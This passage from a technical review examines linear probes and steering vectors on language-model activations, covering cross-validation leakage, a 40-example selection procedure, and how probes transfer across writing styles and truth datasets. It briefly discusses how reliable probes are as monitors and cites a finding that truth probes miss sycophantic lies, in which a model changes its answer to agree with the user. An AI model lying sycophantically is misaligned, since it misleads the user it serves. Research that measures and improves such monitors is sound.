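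Near-duplicates can leak information between folds even if every calculation stays inside its fold. Gao and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, where several statements can be about the same subject. With random splits, RAPTOR led the nonlinear method xRFM by 1.94 points at the chosen layer. When all statements about a subject were kept together, the lead fell to 0.01 points. Both methods became more accurate, so the random splits had not simply inflated the scores. One possible reason is that statements about the same subject often have opposite labels, which could cause errors in a method that relies on similar training examples. Paraphrases, tokens from the same conversation and synthetic texts based on the same real example should also be kept together.

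*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is a good example of the whole process. It used 100 prompts and 8,192-dimensional activations to train probes that predicted whether a model's answer would fall into a particular category, and 42 of the answers did. It measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation and chose the ridge penalty with a second cross-validation inside each training portion. It then shuffled the labels and reran the entire procedure 200 times per layer to measure how well probes score on meaningless labels. If a step leaks labels, the shuffled runs will score above chance too. Shuffling doesn't reveal leakage through near-duplicates, though, because it gives them unrelated labels.

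### A procedure for 20 labels per class

Suppose a researcher has 40 labelled texts, half of them positive, with one activation from each. The procedure below includes Δμ among the candidates and fits the final probe on all 40 texts.

1. **Fix the layer in advance.** Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model before seeing any results. Averaged over three concepts, its AUROC was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths in every model. That is only three models, but a search over layers with 40 labels could easily do worse.

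2. **Make five folds,** each with four positives and four negatives, and keep near-duplicates in the same fold.

3. **Choose a short list of candidates.** A reasonable list is Δμ and ridge logistic probes with C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on rescaled activations. A longer list gives chance more opportunities to pick the winner.

4. **Score each candidate on each fold.** Compute the centre, the scale and the direction from the other 32 examples. The AUROC for the fold is the share of its 16 positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Repeat with 20 random assignments to folds and average the results. This takes 400 logistic fits, which are quick at this size. The repeats average out the luck of the split, but not the luck of having drawn these 40 texts.

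5. **Pick the strongest penalty whose average AUROC is within 0.04 of the best,** counting Δμ as the strongest of all. The margin is a judgement: it is roughly the standard error of the difference if each AUROC has a standard error of 0.05 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7. The rule keeps Δμ when the candidates are nearly tied, but abandons it when it is clearly worse. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, which used far more labels, Δμ trailed the best probe by at least 0.07.

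6. **Retrain the chosen probe on all 40 texts,** recomputing the centre and scale. Keep C the same rather than λ, as the revised RAPTOR does.

7. **Estimate performance with an outer loop.** The winning score from step 4 is too optimistic because it helped to select the probe. Hold out eight texts, run steps 2 to 5 on the other 32 with four folds instead of five, retrain the winner on those 32, and score it on the eight. Do this for each of the five outer folds. If the average AUROC is 0.90, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to nearly 1.

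## Whether the ranking holds on new data and for other uses

Most of the comparisons so far scored each probe on held-out examples from the same source as its training set. The most accurate probe on those examples can be a poor choice for monitoring, where the text will differ from the training examples. Researchers also use probe directions to describe how a model represents a concept and to steer the model, and the same probe can be a poor choice for those uses too.

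### Filters and patterns

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguished filters from patterns in brain recordings. The distinction applies equally to activations. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from data, and a pattern is the direction along which the signal changes the data. LDA and logistic probes are filters, while the mean difference, Δμ, estimates the pattern.

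Their simplest example has two sensors. One records the signal s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only x₁. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the distractor and recovers s exactly. It gives both sensors equally large weights, although x₂ contains none of the signal. In another of their examples, the best filter gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one, so using the weights to locate the signal would point to the wrong sensor.

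In a language model, s might represent whether a text is true, and d its length. Suppose s is +1 or −1, and d follows a standard normal distribution in the training data. The table gives each direction's accuracy on new data, with the threshold at zero.

| New data | Pattern (1, 0) | Filter (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 84% | 100% |
| Distractor five times as large | 58% | 100% |
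| Distractor absent from x₁ | 100% | 84% |
| Distractor reversed in x₂ | 84% | 69% |

The filter stays perfect however large the distractor grows, as long as d affects both coordinates in the same way. When that relation changes, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. The mean difference is therefore more robust to some kinds of change but not all. It can also do worse than the filter if true statements in the training set happen to be longer than false ones, because Δμ then includes some length. The filter still removes length if there are enough examples to estimate how it varies within each class.

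Accurate probes for one concept can therefore point in quite different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA. The three directions were distinct. The mean difference barely beat the 0.80 scored by a classifier given only the type of conflict.

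### Medical statements in four writing styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed the style of texts while keeping their content. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions of 400 questions (800 texts), and tested them on the other 100 questions in every register.

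From textbook prose to the other registers, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for the logistic probe and 0.075 for the mean difference. The logistic probe scored about 0.78 on textbook prose and the mean difference about 0.75, so both ended up near 0.68 on the other registers. Mishra and colleagues describe the two as matching.

Clinical shorthand was the hardest register for the logistic probe in all four models, and the mean difference beat it there by 0.070 on average. This comparison used the layer that worked best on textbook prose. The logistic probe's average drop, however, came from using the best layer for each register, based on test scores. That drop rose to 0.160 when a single layer was chosen from textbook text alone. Some of the mean difference's advantage on shorthand may therefore come from the logistic probe reading a layer that transfers badly.

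The ridge penalty is unlikely to explain the logistic probe's poor result on shorthand. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty ties the probe too closely to the textbook examples, whereas the mean difference has no penalty. But the mean difference, Δμ, is the strong-penalty end of the ridge path. If regularization were the cause, Δμ should have done worst on shorthand, but it did best.

A likelier explanation is that the penalty was too weak. Mishra and colleagues fixed C at 1, which with 800 examples means λ = 0.00125. Activations had 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, so the probes could easily overfit. In several combinations of model and register, nearly all the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which also suggests a weak penalty. Their explanation could still be right if AUROC on shorthand first falls and then rises as the penalty grows. Rerunning the experiment with C between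 1 and 0.0001 would show whether it does.

No published study appears to have varied the penalty and scored each probe on a different kind of text than it was trained on. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied C from 0.001 to 10 for probes that detect hallucinations, and AUROC changed by at most 0.8%. The penalty could still matter more on other text, because probes that score equally well on one dataset can score differently on another.

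AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold will work on new data. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was a probability of 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' wording and 0.04 on slang. A monitor with its threshold set on textbook prose would make many avoidable errors on other styles of text, even where its ranking was still good. The mean difference is vulnerable to this because a change of style can raise or lower every score.

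On average, changing the training data helped more than changing the method. A logistic probe trained on the same number of questions, spread across all four registers, gained 0.061 AUROC on the three non-textbook registers and lost at most about 0.03 on textbook prose. For two of the models, the gain on shorthand was over 0.12. A researcher with 40 labelled examples to work with can apply this without labelling more, by choosing varied examples.

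### Truth probes on new datasets

The claim that mean differences generalize better comes from Marks and Tegmark, but their accuracy results were more modest. They trained probes on one set of true and false statements, such as statements about where cities are, and tested them on others, including translations and statements with "not". On average, the mean difference was less accurate than logistic regression in LLaMA-2-7B and about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

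The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* made a larger comparison, covering eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, with 400 training questions per probe. It measured each probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. The best of about 1,500 probes was a mean-difference probe, at 92.8%. But one top result among so many probes is weak evidence for the method, and most methods had similar averages.

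LDA was the exception. It beat the mean difference on data from the training source but did clearly worse than every other method on new datasets. A co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same finding in a comment on the post. The two-sensor example predicts this failure when a distractor's relation to the other coordinates changes. But the post used scikit-learn's LDA, which applies no shrinkage by default, and 400 questions are too few to estimate a covariance in 5,120 dimensions. The result may therefore not apply to LDA with a well-shrunken covariance.

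Later studies favoured trained probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. All four failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, and they differed negligibly from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. When Bao and colleagues moved from simple statements to exam and trivia questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a linear support vector machine did best. This method finds the max-margin direction, which is at the opposite end of the ridge path from Δμ.

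In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared how well the mean difference, logistic regression and LDA transferred between five types of truth, from definitions to ethics. They chose logistic regression for their main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had about 1,200 examples for most types, far more than a few-shot researcher would have.

Their probes transferred well between the five types but almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so there is a direction that works across domains, even though training on a single domain doesn't find it.

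They could predict nearly all of the variation in transfer from one quantity. For a probe w_A and a probe w_B trained on the new domain, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the new data. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the new examples. It explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still score texts almost identically. Ordinary cosines, which Gao and colleagues used to measure RAPTOR's stability, are therefore a weak guide to whether two probes will agree on new text.

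The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of regularization or dimensionality reduction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements, and from layer 4 onwards they were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes at middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Cross-validation on the affirmative statements alone would not have shown that the middle layers were better.

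### Changing what the model does

The stronger evidence for the mean difference comes from interventions. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a statement about a Spanish word and asked it to label the statement true or false. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the statement as it would an unaltered one with the opposite truth value. The table shows their results averaged over four training sets.

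| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.68 | 0.97 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference had about three times the effect, although the probes classified these statements about equally well. In the larger model, most of the gap disappeared.

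Part of the gap comes from how they scaled the directions. They set the length of each push so that it moved the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement. For a direction at angle φ to Δμ, that length is ‖Δμ‖ cos φ, so a logistic direction with a cosine of 0.5 got a push half as long as the mean-difference direction did. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects and still found that the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing, so length doesn't explain the whole gap.

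The two-sensor example suggests why steering with a filter has more side effects than steering with the mean difference. Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), turns a negative example into a positive one and leaves the distractor d unchanged. Adding the filter, (1, −1), also raises s by 2, but it lowers d by 1. If d is text length, the model now receives a true statement that looks shorter than it is.

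However, a large causal effect doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from texts unrelated to truth, some with likely endings and some with unlikely ones. It classified true and false statements poorly on several datasets, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it moved answers by 0.70 and 0.54, more than any logistic truth probe did. They suggest this is because truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements.

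A direction that transfers well does not necessarily steer the model well. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one domain increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along a direction shared by all domains slightly reduced performance. *Detection Without Correction* found that pushing activations along a hallucination probe's direction, at one layer and one token, did not correct the model's answers.

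In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering with the mean difference on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when positive and negative activations were better separated along that direction. A researcher can check this separation before steering, but with tens of labels has to measure it on held-out examples.
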